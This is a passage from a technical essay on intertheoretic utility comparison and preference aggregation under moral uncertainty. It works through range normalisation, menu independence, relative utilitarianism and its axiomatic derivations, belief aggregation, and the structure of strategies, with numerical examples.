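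On this view, utility functions should be defined over outcomes, and some outcomes are more achievable than others. Removing an impossible outcome from the model should have little effect. Otherwise, someone could rig the aggregate in favour of one theory by adding impossible outcomes that a rival theory rates as wonderful or terrible.

Suppose an agent has 40% credence in theory 1 and 60% in theory 2. Outcomes X and Y are achievable, but H is not.

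| Outcome | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 |
| H | 5 | −90 |

With only X and Y in the model, both theories have a range of 10. X scores 0.4 and Y scores 0.6, so the agent picks Y. If the model also includes H, an outcome that nobody can bring about, theory 2's range grows to 100 while theory 1's stays at 10. The difference between X and Y then counts for only a tenth as much under theory 2, so the agent picks X instead, by 0.94 to 0.60.

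Armstrong's framework blocks this manoeuvre because it normalises over strategies. If no strategy can lead to H, H doesn't affect any strategy's expected utility. But if the agent could bring about H, even though it never would, the strategy of deliberately causing H sets theory 2's range, and X wins again. Armstrong concedes in a 2018 post that it isn't clear why the worst case should matter.

*Best utility normalisation method to date?* (Armstrong, 2019) proposes a normalisation that strategies of this kind don't affect. It uses a random dictator, which picks a theory with probability equal to the agent's credence in it and follows that theory's best strategy. The unit for each theory is the gap between its best value and its expected value under the random dictator. In the example, the gap is 10 − 4 = 6 for theory 1 and 10 − 6 = 4 for theory 2, so X scores 0.67 and Y scores 1.5. Including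 H changes nothing, because neither theory ranks it first. Armstrong noticed that this method counts credence twice, so odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of theory 2 become an advantage of 2.25 to 1 in the totals. The method also violates menu independence when the deleted strategy is some theory's favourite, as C was in the three-strategy proof.

The intuition about impossible outcomes therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the commenter wanted, because range normalisation over achievable options is fully consistent with it but still violates menu independence.

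### Committing before the facts are known

The commenter also raised the counter-argument that an agent may have to choose how to combine its theories before it knows which outcomes are achievable. From that standpoint, a policy is Pareto-optimal only if the theories' relative weights don't depend on which outcomes turn out to be achievable.

For example, suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and will face one of two situations, each with probability one half.

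| Situation | Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X₁ | 10 | 0 |
| First | Y₁ | 0 | 8 |
| First | H₁ | −90 | 4 |
| Second | X₂ | 8 | 0 |
| Second | Y₂ | 0 | 10 |
| Second | H₂ | 4 | −90 |

If the agent waits and then range-normalises over the available options, H₁ reduces the influence of theory 1 in the first situation, and the agent picks Y₁. In the second situation, H₂ reduces the influence of theory 2, and the agent picks X₂. In advance, this policy has an expected value of 4 under each theory. The opposite policy, X₁ in the first situation and Y₂ in the second, is better under both theories, with an expected value of 5 under each. An agent that fixed equal weights beforehand would follow it. By Harsanyi's theorem, an agent that respects unanimity over lotteries needs a single set of weights for all the situations it might face.

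These weights may reflect outcomes that later prove impossible. The agent in the example sets them while H₁ and H₂ are both still possible, though only one will be available. So an agent that commits in advance can ignore outcomes it always knew were impossible, but not those it has only just ruled out. The commenter left the conflict unresolved.

Committing in advance can also make later choices swing sharply, as a comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* points out. Suppose the stakes for total utilitarianism grow with the size of the universe, while the stakes for average utilitarianism are always 1. The universe has size 1 with 99% probability and size 1,000 with 1% probability, so the expected stakes for total utilitarianism are 10.99. If an agent divides total utilitarianism's stakes by this number and then discovers that the universe is large, it will find 91 times as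 much at stake under total utilitarianism as under average utilitarianism. If the universe turns out to be small, it will find only 0.09 times as much.

Armstrong suggested normalising separately for each possible size but was not satisfied with the idea, because it gives total utilitarianism less weight in large universes and more in small ones. It would also bring back the problem in the previous example, since the weights would depend on what the agent discovers. Without separate normalisation, the swing in total utilitarianism's influence is less troubling when judged in advance, because the theory loses influence in the small universe, where little is at stake by its standards, and gains influence in the large one.

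### Normalising over one decision or over all of them

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* draws a related distinction between narrow and broad methods. A narrow method puts the theories on a common scale separately for each decision, using only the options available in it. A broad method sets the scale once for all the decisions the agent might face. In the paper's preferred version, broad range normalisation divides each theory's values by its average range across possible sets of options, weighted by the agent's prior probability of facing each set.

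Narrow methods can recommend cycles. The paper's proof uses three theories, R, S and T, which value three options as follows.

| Theory | Credence | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only A and B are available, a narrow method uses only which option each theory prefers. R and T favour B, with a combined credence of 0.7. Between B and C, R and S favour C, also with 0.7. Between C and A, S and T favour A, with 0.6. The agent therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C, the same preferences as in the voting paradox. Every narrow statistical method gives this result because they all reduce to a weighted vote when there are two options.

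A method that sets the scale over all three options avoids the cycle. The theories assign the same three values in different orders, so they need no rescaling, and the expected values are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C. The agent then prefers C to A, even though it has 60% credence in theories that rank A higher, because R places C two units above A, while S and T each place A one unit above C.

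The paper treats cycles as a reason to reject narrow methods, though not necessarily a decisive one. It gives more weight to narrow methods' inability to represent differences in stakes. Whether to tell a lie may be a minor question for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian, but a narrow method gives every theory the same stakes in every decision.

Broad methods also reduce the problem of far-fetched options. Suppose that H, which scores −90 under theory 2, has a 1% chance of being available. Theory 2's expected range is then 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.9. When only X and Y are available, Y wins by 0.55 to 0.40, as it would if H were impossible. But a more extreme score can still change the result. If H scored −9,990 under theory 2, the theory's expected range would be 109.9, and X would win.

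A broad method satisfies menu independence because removing an option from the menu doesn't affect the scale. It violates Arrow's condition because preferences about options that are not on the menu help to set that scale. A narrow method uses only the available options but violates menu independence. Weakened forms of the two conditions can justify either the broad or the narrow version of range normalisation.

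Broad methods are hard to apply because an agent rarely knows where an option stands among all the options it could ever face. The paper defends its method as a criterion for what is correct, which need not be easy to apply. Broad methods also require a choice of probabilities. If the agent used its current credences, the scale would shift as it learned and acted, and it might choose A knowing that it would then wish it had chosen B. The paper therefore uses the agent's fundamental prior, which is the agent's credences before any evidence.

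The philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested normalising over all conceivable options instead. One difficulty is that a theory's rating of an option may depend on what else is available. Sen's example is a guest who won't take the last apple from a bowl but would take an apple if there were two. The example also challenges menu independence, although one can answer it by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different options.

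### A dollar as the unit

A commenter on Armstrong's 2018 post proposed giving an extra dollar the same value under every theory, which takes the idea of a fixed scale further. The scale depends only on the comparison between having the dollar and not having it, so the rest of the menu has no influence. In the three-strategy example, if a dollar is worth one unit of both u and v, B beats A by 3 to 2 whether or not C is available. The proposal achieves menu independence by giving up symmetry, and it violates Arrow's condition because the ranking of A and B depends on preferences about money.

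Armstrong's 2019 post *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* argues that most normalisations measure how much utility someone would pay to replace one outcome with another. Range normalisation uses the amount one would pay to take control of a decision from a nemesis who would make the worst possible choices. Max-mean normalisation replaces the nemesis with a random process. Scaling by a dollar is similar, but uses a much smaller and more familiar exchange.

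The commenter defended the proposal by arguing that most real decisions involve small changes. Armstrong had objected that a dollar reveals only local properties of a utility function. The commenter replied that diminishing returns connect the local properties to the global ones, especially for someone who can gamble. For theories on which money matters little, the commenter suggested using a broad basket of resources, such as a small share of everything one owns.

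But the choice of basket matters. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* makes this point about consumer surplus, the standard economic measure of consumers' welfare, which also scales everyone's utility by the value of one good. Suppose Alice values a unit of good m at 1 and a unit of good g at 3, while Bob values them at 2 and 1. One option gives Alice a unit of g, and another gives Bob two units of m. Measured in m, Alice's gain is 3 and Bob's is 2. Measured in g, Alice's gain is 1 and Bob's is 4, so the better option depends on which good is the unit.

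The commenter noticed a sign error in the original reasoning, which revealed a more serious fault. Many theories have diminishing returns to money, so the less an agent spends on a theory, the more an extra dollar is worth under it. Giving that dollar a fixed value therefore reduces the theory's weight, and the agent spends even less on it. Suppose an agent has 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another, each theory values the money spent on it logarithmically, and the agent starts by dividing $100 equally. Rescaling by the value of a dollar and dividing the money again gives $60 to $40. Repeating this gives about $69 to $31, then $77 to $23, and the second theory's share eventually approaches zero. The commenter concluded that the approach might still suit the task of learning someone's values but was wrong for moral uncertainty.

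The commenter also suggested dividing resources among the theories for now, perhaps equally, and postponing most of the bargaining until people understand aggregation better. This delays the choice of an exchange rate, but it works only when the theories disagree about how to use something divisible.

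## Weaker independence axioms and relative utilitarianism

Range normalisation violates both menu independence and Arrow's condition, but it satisfies a weaker axiom that excludes many of its rivals. Dhillon and Mertens quote a passage that gives the reasoning behind this axiom. The evidence that someone prefers x to y strongly, and not just slightly, is how they compare the two with other options. A rule that responds to strength of preference must therefore take other options into account, which Arrow's condition forbids. Dhillon and Mertens keep the part of the condition that this argument does not challenge and add several milder axioms. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all these axioms.

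### Redundant alternatives

An option is redundant relative to a set of options if there is a lottery over the set that everyone considers exactly as good as that option. The axiom of independence of redundant alternatives compares two profiles, which are lists of everyone's preferences. If each person ranks the lotteries over some set the same way in both profiles, and every option outside the set is redundant relative to it in both, then the group must also rank those lotteries the same way in both.

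In the following example, Alice changes her mind about D, and nothing else changes.

| Option | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, later 0.25 | 0.5 |

At first, Alice and Bob both value D exactly as much as an even lottery between Y and Z. Afterwards, they both value it as much as a lottery with a one-quarter chance of X, a one-half chance of Y and a one-quarter chance of Z. D is redundant both times, so the group's ranking of lotteries over X, Y and Z must not change.

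Range normalisation passes this test, with X and Y tied before and after the change. Redundant options can't affect anyone's range, because a lottery is never better for anyone than its best option or worse than its worst. Variance normalisation fails. Alice's variance falls from 0.188 to 0.168, while Bob's stays at 0.172. As a result, Y beats X by 2.41 to 2.31 before the change, but X beats Y by 2.44 to 2.41 afterwards. Max-mean, mean-min and mean difference normalisation also change Alice's scale but not Bob's if they weight all four options equally, so they fail too. This axiom therefore allows only range normalisation out of Armstrong's five, whereas full symmetry allowed all of them and menu independence allowed none.

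It also avoids the clash in the three-strategy proof. That proof deleted strategy C, which had a value of 2 under u. Neither remaining strategy had a value above 1.5 under u, so C was not redundant and the axiom does not apply.

Brandl (2021), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives an example of what the weaker axiom allows and Arrow's condition does not. One person assigns f and g the values 1 and 0, another assigns them 0 and 1, and both assign h the same value α. Arrow's condition requires the same group ranking for every α strictly between 0 and 1, although h is nearly as bad as each person's worst option when α is 0.01 and nearly as good as each person's best when α is 0.99. Relative utilitarianism ranks h last when α is below one half and first when it is above. Independence of redundant alternatives permits this because h is redundant only when α is one half.

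*Relative Utilitarianism* concerns a fixed menu, but *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* states a version of the axiom for changing menus. Under this version, deleting options must not change the ranking of the remaining ones if every deleted option is redundant relative to them. Range normalisation also satisfies this version. Neither version covers an option that everybody considers terrible, which can widen people's ranges without being redundant. Gonczarowski and Segev note that relative utilitarianism is sensitive to such options.

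The axiom alone allows rules other than range normalisation. Each option can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are people's utilities. Lotteries fill in the region between the points, and a redundant option lies inside the region that the others cover. A rule satisfies the axiom if its weights depend only on the shape of this region. The Nash rule that earlier produced u/3 + v/4 satisfies it, because the rule selects the point in the region with the highest product of gains. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* uses a similar product rule to show that independence of redundant alternatives would be too weak to yield relative utilitarianism in the paper's own set of axioms.

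### How the axioms fix the weights

Dhillon and Mertens use six more axioms. Monotonicity requires that the group not turn against a lottery because someone changes their mind in its favour. Continuity requires small changes in people's preferences to have small effects on the group's. Anonymity requires treating people equally. The other three are very mild: the group is indifferent if everyone is, is not always indifferent, and does not always oppose a person who is the only one to care.

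The argument begins with Harsanyi's theorem, under which the group's utility function is a weighted sum in each profile, but the weights can differ between profiles. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) describes two ways the weights could vary. A paternalistic planner might give little weight to anyone with "bad taste", such as people who rank a above b. A planner who wanted to protect minorities might give extra weight to anyone with unusual preferences.

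The argument first excludes minority protection. Brandl uses a slightly stronger form of monotonicity, which makes this step easy to follow. Suppose Carol is indifferent between all options and then acquires preferences. If the group was indifferent between two lotteries beforehand, Carol's new preference must break the tie, so the group's new utility function is a combination of Carol's function and the group's old one. Alice's and Bob's preferences enter this combination only through the old function, so Carol's preferences can't affect their weights relative to each other. In general, each person's weight can depend only on that person's own preferences. This excludes both minority protection and the Nash rule.

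Independence of redundant alternatives then excludes paternalism. In the example with D, let a and b be the weights on Alice's and Bob's range-normalised functions. X is worth a to the group and Y is worth b, so any change in the ratio of a to b would change how the group ranks some lotteries over X, Y and Z. Under the axiom, Alice's change of mind doesn't affect those rankings, so the ratio stays the same. Bob's preferences haven't changed, so b hasn't either, and a must also be unchanged. A chain of small changes like this connects any two utility functions that Alice might have, so her weight is a constant. Anonymity makes everyone's constant the same.

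None of these axioms refers to the names of the options, yet the resulting rule satisfies full symmetry, largely because of independence of redundant alternatives. Brandl describes a rule that starts from a fixed preference and gives more weight to people whose preferences are closer to it. This rule favours particular options and satisfies all of Brandl's axioms except independence. So someone who rejects full symmetry, as the commenter on Armstrong's post did, can still end up with a rule that doesn't depend on labels. To avoid this, a critic could object to the chain of small changes, which, like the proof by d'Aspremont and Gevers, may rely on utilities that are impossible when options have parts.

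An agent weighing moral theories does not need the anonymity axiom. Brandl's proof shows that the remaining axioms still yield a sum of range-normalised functions with fixed positive weights, and the agent can use its credences as the weights.

Continuity needs an exception, because relative utilitarianism is not continuous in the ordinary sense. In an example from Börgers and Choo, one person assigns three options the values 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and another assigns them 0, 0.5 − 0.5ε and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1. For any positive ε, the group has the same preferences, ranking the second option first and the other two equal. When ε is zero, the group is indifferent between all three. Graciela Chichilnisky had proved that no anonymous rule that respects unanimity can be continuous in the ordinary sense. Brandl's definition of continuity permits jumps to complete indifference, and range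 normalisation would need a similar exception to meet Armstrong's continuity requirement.

### Other derivations of relative utilitarianism

Dhillon (1998), in *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism*, tried to do without continuity, on the grounds that it has no clear ethical meaning, and replaced it with an extended Pareto axiom. For any division of society into two groups, the axiom requires each group to have a collective preference such that society prefers p to q whenever both groups do. This has a similar effect to monotonicity, since it prevents outsiders' preferences from changing the relative weights within a group. Dhillon also assumes anonymity and Weak IIA, a version of independence of redundant alternatives.

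Börgers and Choo found errors in both the statement and the proof of Dhillon's main theorem, and they do not know whether the errors can be fixed. They also noticed that Dhillon defines a neutrality axiom but never uses it.

Börgers and Choo's own derivation assumes directly what Dhillon tried to derive from extended Pareto. It is based on the rate at which a planner trades one person's chance of getting their favourite option against another's. For example, if the planner is willing to move two percentage points of probability from Alice's best option to her worst to move one point from Bob's worst to his best, the rate is two to one. A separability axiom makes the rate between two people depend only on those two people's preferences. An invariance axiom keeps the rate fixed when people revise their views about redundant options. Anonymity then makes the rate one to one. The theorem covers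 only a restricted class of profiles, with at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo offer their axioms as a description of how a planner might behave, not as a guide to how one should.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, take a shorter route that needs only one profile. Every lottery is as good for Alice as some gamble between her best and worst outcomes. They measure the strength of her preference for p over q by the difference between the chances of the best outcome in the two matching gambles. Their impartiality axiom requires society to be indifferent between p and q when Alice prefers p to q exactly as strongly as Bob prefers q to p and everyone else is indifferent. If the strength is 0.3 on each side, Harsanyi's weighted sum gives 0.3a − 0.3b = 0, so Alice's weight a equals Bob's weight b.

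The proof is short because the definition of strength already contains the range-normalised scale. The same proof could derive variance normalisation if strength were measured in standard deviations. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure rests on a normative judgement and that the arguments for it are contentious. They defend it partly by citing the economist Lionel Robbins, who held that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical principle rather than a scientific finding.

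| Derivation | Limits a weight to the person's own preferences | Makes the weight constant | Makes weights equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhillon and Mertens | Monotonicity and continuity | Independence of redundant alternatives | Anonymity |
| Dhillon | Extended Pareto | Weak IIA | Anonymity |
| Börgers and Choo | Separability | Invariance | Anonymity |
| Karni and Weymark | Not needed | The measure of strength | Impartiality |

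Dhillon credits anonymity with making utilities comparable between people, because it stops a rule from using different scales for different people. But anonymity requires only that everyone's scale come from the same formula, and variance normalisation also meets that requirement. Independence of redundant alternatives determines the formula, except in Karni and Weymark's derivation.

### When people disagree about the facts

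All these results concern lotteries with known probabilities. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of decision, people instead choose between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Each person has a belief, which gives probabilities to the states, and a utility function over outcomes.

Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's approach fails in this setting. If society also maximises expected utility, with its own belief and utility function, and respects unanimity, it must adopt one person's preferences outright unless everyone has the same belief or the same utility function.

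The case of two people shows why. Take a bet that pays outcome x if event E occurs and otherwise pays some outcome that every utility function rates at 0. By the Pareto principle, society's value for the bet is a weighted sum, and it must also equal society's own probability for E times its own utility for x:

a·P₁(E)·u₁(x) + b·P₂(E)·u₂(x) = P(E)·u(x).

This must hold for every event and every outcome. A sum of two products reduces to a single product in this way only if the beliefs match, the utility functions are proportional, or one weight is zero, which makes the other person a dictator.

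Mongin also identified a reason to give up the Pareto principle here. People may agree on an act only because their disagreements about facts and values cancel out, which Mongin called spurious unanimity. In an example adapted from Brandl, act f leads to outcome a in state 1 and outcome b in state 2, while act g leads to outcome c in both.

| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Value of f | Value of g |
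|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Bill | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Ann prefers f because she expects a, which Bill considers worthless, and Bill prefers it because he expects b, which Ann considers worthless. No shared belief would make both of them prefer f, because Ann would prefer it only if state 1 were more than 80% likely, and Bill only if state 2 were.

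In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only to acts whose outcomes have the same probabilities under everyone's beliefs. Under this restricted principle, society's utility function is still a linear combination of individual utility functions and, more surprisingly, its beliefs are a linear combination of individual beliefs. Like Harsanyi's theorem, this result does not determine the weights.

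An agent undecided between moral theories avoids Mongin's problem if it evaluates every theory using the same beliefs about the world. Brandl notes that when all beliefs are identical, the setting again reduces to lotteries.

### Brandl's theorem and structured menus

Brandl fixes the weights for both beliefs and utilities with six axioms.

- Restricted monotonicity: suppose society is indifferent between f and g, and a completely indifferent person then acquires preferences. Society must adopt that person's preference between f and g, provided the person's belief and society's earlier belief give each act's outcomes the same probabilities.
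- Independence of redundant acts: society's ranking of a suitable set of acts does not depend on people's preferences about redundant acts outside the set.
- Faithfulness: society is indifferent between all acts if everyone is.
- No belief imposition: society's belief never equals one person's belief unless society would have held it without that person.
- Continuity, in the sense that permits jumps to complete indifference.
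- Anonymity.

The only rule that satisfies these axioms averages people's beliefs and adds their range-normalised utility functions, leaving out anyone who is completely indifferent. In the example, the average belief gives each state a probability of one half. Act f is then worth 0.5 on both Ann's and Bill's utility functions, for a total of 1, while g totals 1.6. Society chooses g although both Ann and Bill prefer f.

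The theorem assumes at least three people and four outcomes. It also excludes profiles in which everyone who is not completely indifferent has either the same utility function or its exact opposite, because a rule that returned complete indifference in those cases would satisfy all six axioms. An earlier version, *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), has no such exclusion. It lets group membership vary and requires a one-member group to adopt that member's preferences.

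The independence axiom uses the structure of acts by applying only to regular sets. A regular set contains every act that responds only to certain chosen events and produces only certain chosen outcomes. Suppose there are two states, rain and sun, and three outcomes, coffee, tea and juice. This makes nine acts, such as coffee if it rains and juice if it's sunny. Restricting the outcomes to coffee and tea gives a regular set of four acts. Preventing acts from responding to the weather gives a regular set of three. But the set that contains always coffee, always tea, and coffee in rain with tea in sun is not regular, because it lacks tea in rain with coffee in sun. Of the 511 non-empty sets of these nine acts, only 11 are regular.

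A regular set therefore has a product structure, containing every combination of one permitted outcome per permitted event. Brandl also requires everyone to be indifferent between each act outside the set and some act inside it. The earlier version calls such a set rich, and the final version calls it co-redundant. Finally, the permitted events must be finely divisible, so that any event with positive probability contains a less likely one. The small example illustrates only the shape of regular sets, since two states are too few to meet this last condition.

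Brandl imposes these conditions because, on a set that is too sparse, the same preferences can fit several combinations of belief and utility. Two profiles could then agree on the whole set but differ in the beliefs and utilities that the rule combines, so Brandl's own rule would violate the axiom. This makes the commenter's objection more precise: if a rule depends on how an option's parts fit together, an independence axiom must keep enough combinations of those parts to show how they fit.

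### Keeping unanimity or updating

Yves Sprumont kept the full Pareto principle and dropped the requirement that society maximise expected utility with a single belief. Sprumont's 2019 rule adds up each person's expected utility, calculated with that person's own belief and range-normalised utility function. The totals are 1.8 for f and 1.6 for g, so the rule ranks f above g, as Ann and Bill spuriously agree. The rule produces a social ranking of acts without a social belief about which state is likely.

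Sprumont's independence axiom is stronger than Brandl's because it applies whenever a set contains a best and a worst act for each person, even if the acts outside it are not redundant. Strategies A, B and C from the three-strategy proof show the difference for lotteries. A and C include the best and worst strategies under both u and v, so an axiom like Sprumont's would prevent B from affecting the ranking of A and C. Brandl's axiom would not, because B is not redundant. It gives u and v 1.5 each, while every lottery over A and C gives them a total of only 2.

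Sprumont proposed a rule in 2018 that ranks acts by a weighted product of people's expected utilities, each measured from that person's worst outcome. The weights may depend on everyone's beliefs. The rule doesn't depend on anyone's best outcome, so adding an outcome that nobody finds worse than their current worst leaves the ranking of the existing acts unchanged, even if the new outcome is someone's favourite. With equal weights, f scores 0.81 and g scores 0.64, so this rule also ranks f above g.

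Another drawback of averaging beliefs, for an agent that will make observations, is that the result depends on whether the averaging comes before or after learning. Suppose Ann gives three states probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%, and Bill gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. If they learn that the third state is false and then average their beliefs, the first state has a probability of 62.5%. If they average first and then learn this, it has a probability of 70%. Franz Dietrich showed in 2019 that making the order irrelevant, together with continuity and a weak Pareto condition, requires a geometric mean of beliefs, which gives about 63% in either order. Dietrich's theorem does not determine the utility weights, which may depend on everyone's utility functions.

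### Aggregating in stages

Relative utilitarianism is also sensitive to grouping. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori, 2026) studies representative consistency, an axiom that Christopher Chambers introduced in 2008. Suppose a population is divided into districts, and each resident's preference is replaced with the collective preference that the rule gives for their district. The axiom requires the rule to give the same result for the new profile as for the original.

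Suppose Alice values x, y and z at 1, 0.5 and 0, Bob values them at 0, 0.5 and 1, and Carol is indifferent. Relative utilitarianism makes the group indifferent between the three options. But if Alice and Carol form a district, its collective preference is the same as Alice's. Two people now count in favour of x and one against, so x wins.

Mori proves that when there are at least three options, no rule for expected-utility preferences can satisfy representative consistency, anonymity, neutrality and the weak Pareto principle (if everyone strictly prefers p to q, so does society). The proof uses a permutation that rotates three options, but requiring fewer symmetries would not make representative consistency compatible with the strong Pareto principle, which Harsanyi's theorem used. Mori proves that these two conditions conflict even without anonymity or neutrality.

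The argument needs three people. Alice cares only about getting x, Bob cares only about getting y, and Carol is indifferent. Let r be the collective preference of Alice and Bob. If they form a district, the profile becomes r, r and indifference, and strong Pareto makes the overall result r. If Alice and Carol form a district instead, Carol receives a copy of Alice's preference. Then putting Alice and Bob in a district gives the profile r, r and Alice's preference, which must also result in r. But r differs from Alice's preference, because r ranks y above z and Alice is indifferent between them. There are therefore two lotteries that r ranks equally and Alice doesn't. In the last profile, two people are indifferent between these lotteries and the third has a strict preference. Strong Pareto requires the group to share that preference, so the result can't be r.

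Dhillon's extended Pareto axiom also involves groups but leads to no such conflict. It lets a group's influence depend on how far its members agree, whereas representative consistency gives a divided district as much influence as a united one. An agent weighing moral theories faces the same problem if it merges several related theories into one and gives the result their combined credence. If the theories' preferences mostly cancel out, range normalisation will rescale the small remaining differences to the full range.

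### One formula for people and for states

*Consistency in collective decision-making under uncertainty* (Gonzalez and Huynh, 2026) connects aggregation across people with aggregation across states of the world. In its model, one function combines each person's utilities across states, and a selection rule picks the best options given everyone's utilities. The paper's axiom, Aggregation Consistency, requires that if the rule would pick the same options in every state, it also picks them before anyone knows the state.

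Suppose Ann values policy a at 16 and policy b at 7, while Bill values a at 1 and b at 7. In a second state, Ann and Bill have exchanged utilities. By anonymity, the rule picks the same policy in both states, so by Aggregation Consistency it also picks that policy when nobody knows which state is real. At that stage, Ann and Bill each face values of 16 and 1 for a, and 7 and 7 for b, so they must agree, and the rule must respect their agreement. Society therefore combines the utilities of different people with the same function that each person uses across states.

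If that function is an ordinary average, a scores 8.5 and beats b, which scores 7. If it averages square roots and squares the result, a scores 6.25, so b wins. Under standard conditions, the function belongs to one of two families. The first transforms utilities, averages them and reverses the transformation, which gives generalised forms of utilitarianism. The second takes the minimum or the maximum. The minimum gives John Rawls's principle of judging a policy by how it treats the worst-off person.

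The theorem assumes that utilities are already comparable, so that a 16 for Ann means the same as a 16 for Bill. Exchanging their utilities makes sense only on that assumption, so the theorem does not help to choose a normalisation. Armstrong's permutation argument, which also turns a disagreement about values into uncertainty, requires a common unit from the start too.

### Acts and strategies

A strategy resembles an act, with observations in place of states and actions in place of outcomes. The main difference is that acts draw on the same set of outcomes in every state, while the actions open to an agent can differ from one observation to another. For example, an act can yield coffee whether it is rainy or sunny, but an agent that sees a closed road may have to choose between two detours that don't exist when the road is open.

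Several of the axioms for acts depend on the shared outcomes. For example, Sprumont's 2019 theorem requires that beliefs not affect the ranking of constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state, but a set of strategies may contain no counterpart to a constant act. Regular sets also allow the same outcomes after every event, whereas a natural submenu of strategies might allow two actions after one observation and five after another.

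Separating beliefs from utilities also depends on shared outcomes. Savage's theory can identify a person's belief because an outcome has the same utility in every state. Brandl acknowledges that this fails when people care about the state itself, as when it determines their health. If each observation has its own actions and utilities, doubling an observation's probability affects the agent's ranking of strategies in the same way as doubling the utility differences between its actions. The ranking then shows how much each observation matters, but not whether it matters because it is likely or because the stakes are high.

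## Strategies as plans that respond to observations

Armstrong asked the commenter who rejected symmetry what kind of internal structure strategies have. The reply, under the simple-theory post of *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, starts from an event X, such as rain, that the agent can observe before it acts. A strategy then has two parts, a response s for the case where X occurs and a response t for the case where it doesn't. The agent can combine any s with any t, so the strategy set is a product, S = S_X × S_notX. (Ballots that settle several issues at once have the same form.) If X has probability q, the expected utility of the plan should be

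u(s, t) = q·u_X(s) + (1 − q)·u_notX(t),

where u_X and u_notX are utility functions for the two cases. A utility function of this form factors. Most permutations of S ignore the way strategies divide into parts, and the commenter concluded that these "don't seem like true symmetries". An aggregation rule would then have no duty to respect them.

Suppose the agent chooses between the museum and the cinema if it rains, and between the beach and the park if it doesn't. Call q·u_X(s) the contribution of the response s, and define the contribution of t in the same way. The museum contributes 2, the beach contributes 1, and the cinema and the park contribute 0.

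| If it rains | If it doesn't | Value | Value after swapping the last two plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | Beach | 3 | 3 |
| Museum | Park | 2 | 2 |
| Cinema | Beach | 1 | 0 |
| Cinema | Park | 0 | 1 |

Before the swap, the beach is better than the park by 1, whatever the agent would have done in the rain. After the swap, the beach is better if the agent would have gone to the museum, and the park is better if it would have gone to the cinema. No choice of q, u_X and u_notX produces these values, because in a factored function the values of the first and fourth plans must add up to the same total as those of the second and third, and here the totals are 4 and 2.

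### Counting the symmetries

Renaming the actions within one observation never has this effect. If "beach" and "park" trade places in every plan, the new function still factors. It also still factors if we exchange whole observations, so that each action for rain trades places with an action for dry weather. With m observations and k actions for each, there are k^m strategies and (k^m)! permutations of them. There are k! ways to rename the actions within each observation and m! ways to rearrange the observations, so (k!)^m·m! permutations preserve the structure.

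| Observations | Actions for each | Strategies | All permutations | Structure-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 40,320 | 48 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | about 21 trillion | 1,152 |

No other permutation turns every factored function into a factored one. A factored function whose only values are 0 and 1 can depend on only one observation, because depending on two would give it at least three values. One such function gives 1 to every plan that includes the museum and 0 to the rest. A permutation that keeps every factored function factored must therefore send the plans that share one action to plans that also share one action. It can do this for every action at once only by renaming actions and exchanging observations.

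Exchanging observations is disputable when their probabilities differ. A 10% chance of gaining 20 contributes as much as a 50% chance of gaining 4, so the exchange makes sense in terms of contributions. But someone who regards probability as part of the structure would allow exchanges only between equally likely observations. If no two observations are equally likely, (k!)^m permutations remain, or 4 in the weather example.

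### What the agent observes and what it controls

Whether the strategy set S is a product depends on the agent's relation to X, and one of the commenter's first complaints arose from this. Armstrong's axioms about irrelevant observations originally matched strategies for X with strategies for its absence and required that u(s) = u(σ(s)). The commenter called this a type error, because u takes a whole strategy as its input and, if S is a product, s is only part of one.

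The equation does make sense if the agent controls whether X happens. Each strategy then either brings X about or doesn't, and S is the disjoint union of the two groups, S_X ⊔ S_notX. Suppose a traveller has four ways to proceed from the airport and three from the railway station. If the traveller chooses where to go, there are seven strategies, because each strategy only has to cover the chosen place. If someone else decides and the traveller only finds out on arrival, each strategy must cover both places, so there are twelve. If the agent neither controls nor observes X, neither form applies. Someone who packs before seeing a forecast makes a single choice, and the chance of rain only affects the expected utility of that choice.

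Armstrong answered that the agent fully observes X before acting, and that u(s) meant the utility of s given that X doesn't occur. The commenter objected that this replaced one type error with another, because nothing in the framework defined utility conditional on an event. Armstrong agreed that he had defined the set of utility functions too broadly. Another post in the *Intertheoretic utility comparison* series proposes a fix in its discussion of outcomes, strategies and utilities.

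In that post, a utility function assigns a value to each history, a complete sequence of alternating observations and actions. A strategy's value is the expected utility of the histories it might lead to. The strategy set is structured as a tree, with a disjoint union wherever the agent chooses an action and a product wherever it receives an observation. Armstrong treats strategies as the same if they differ only in situations that never arise. For example, suppose an agent chooses twice between two actions. There are eight complete sets of instructions covering the second choice after each possible first one, but they amount to only four strategies.

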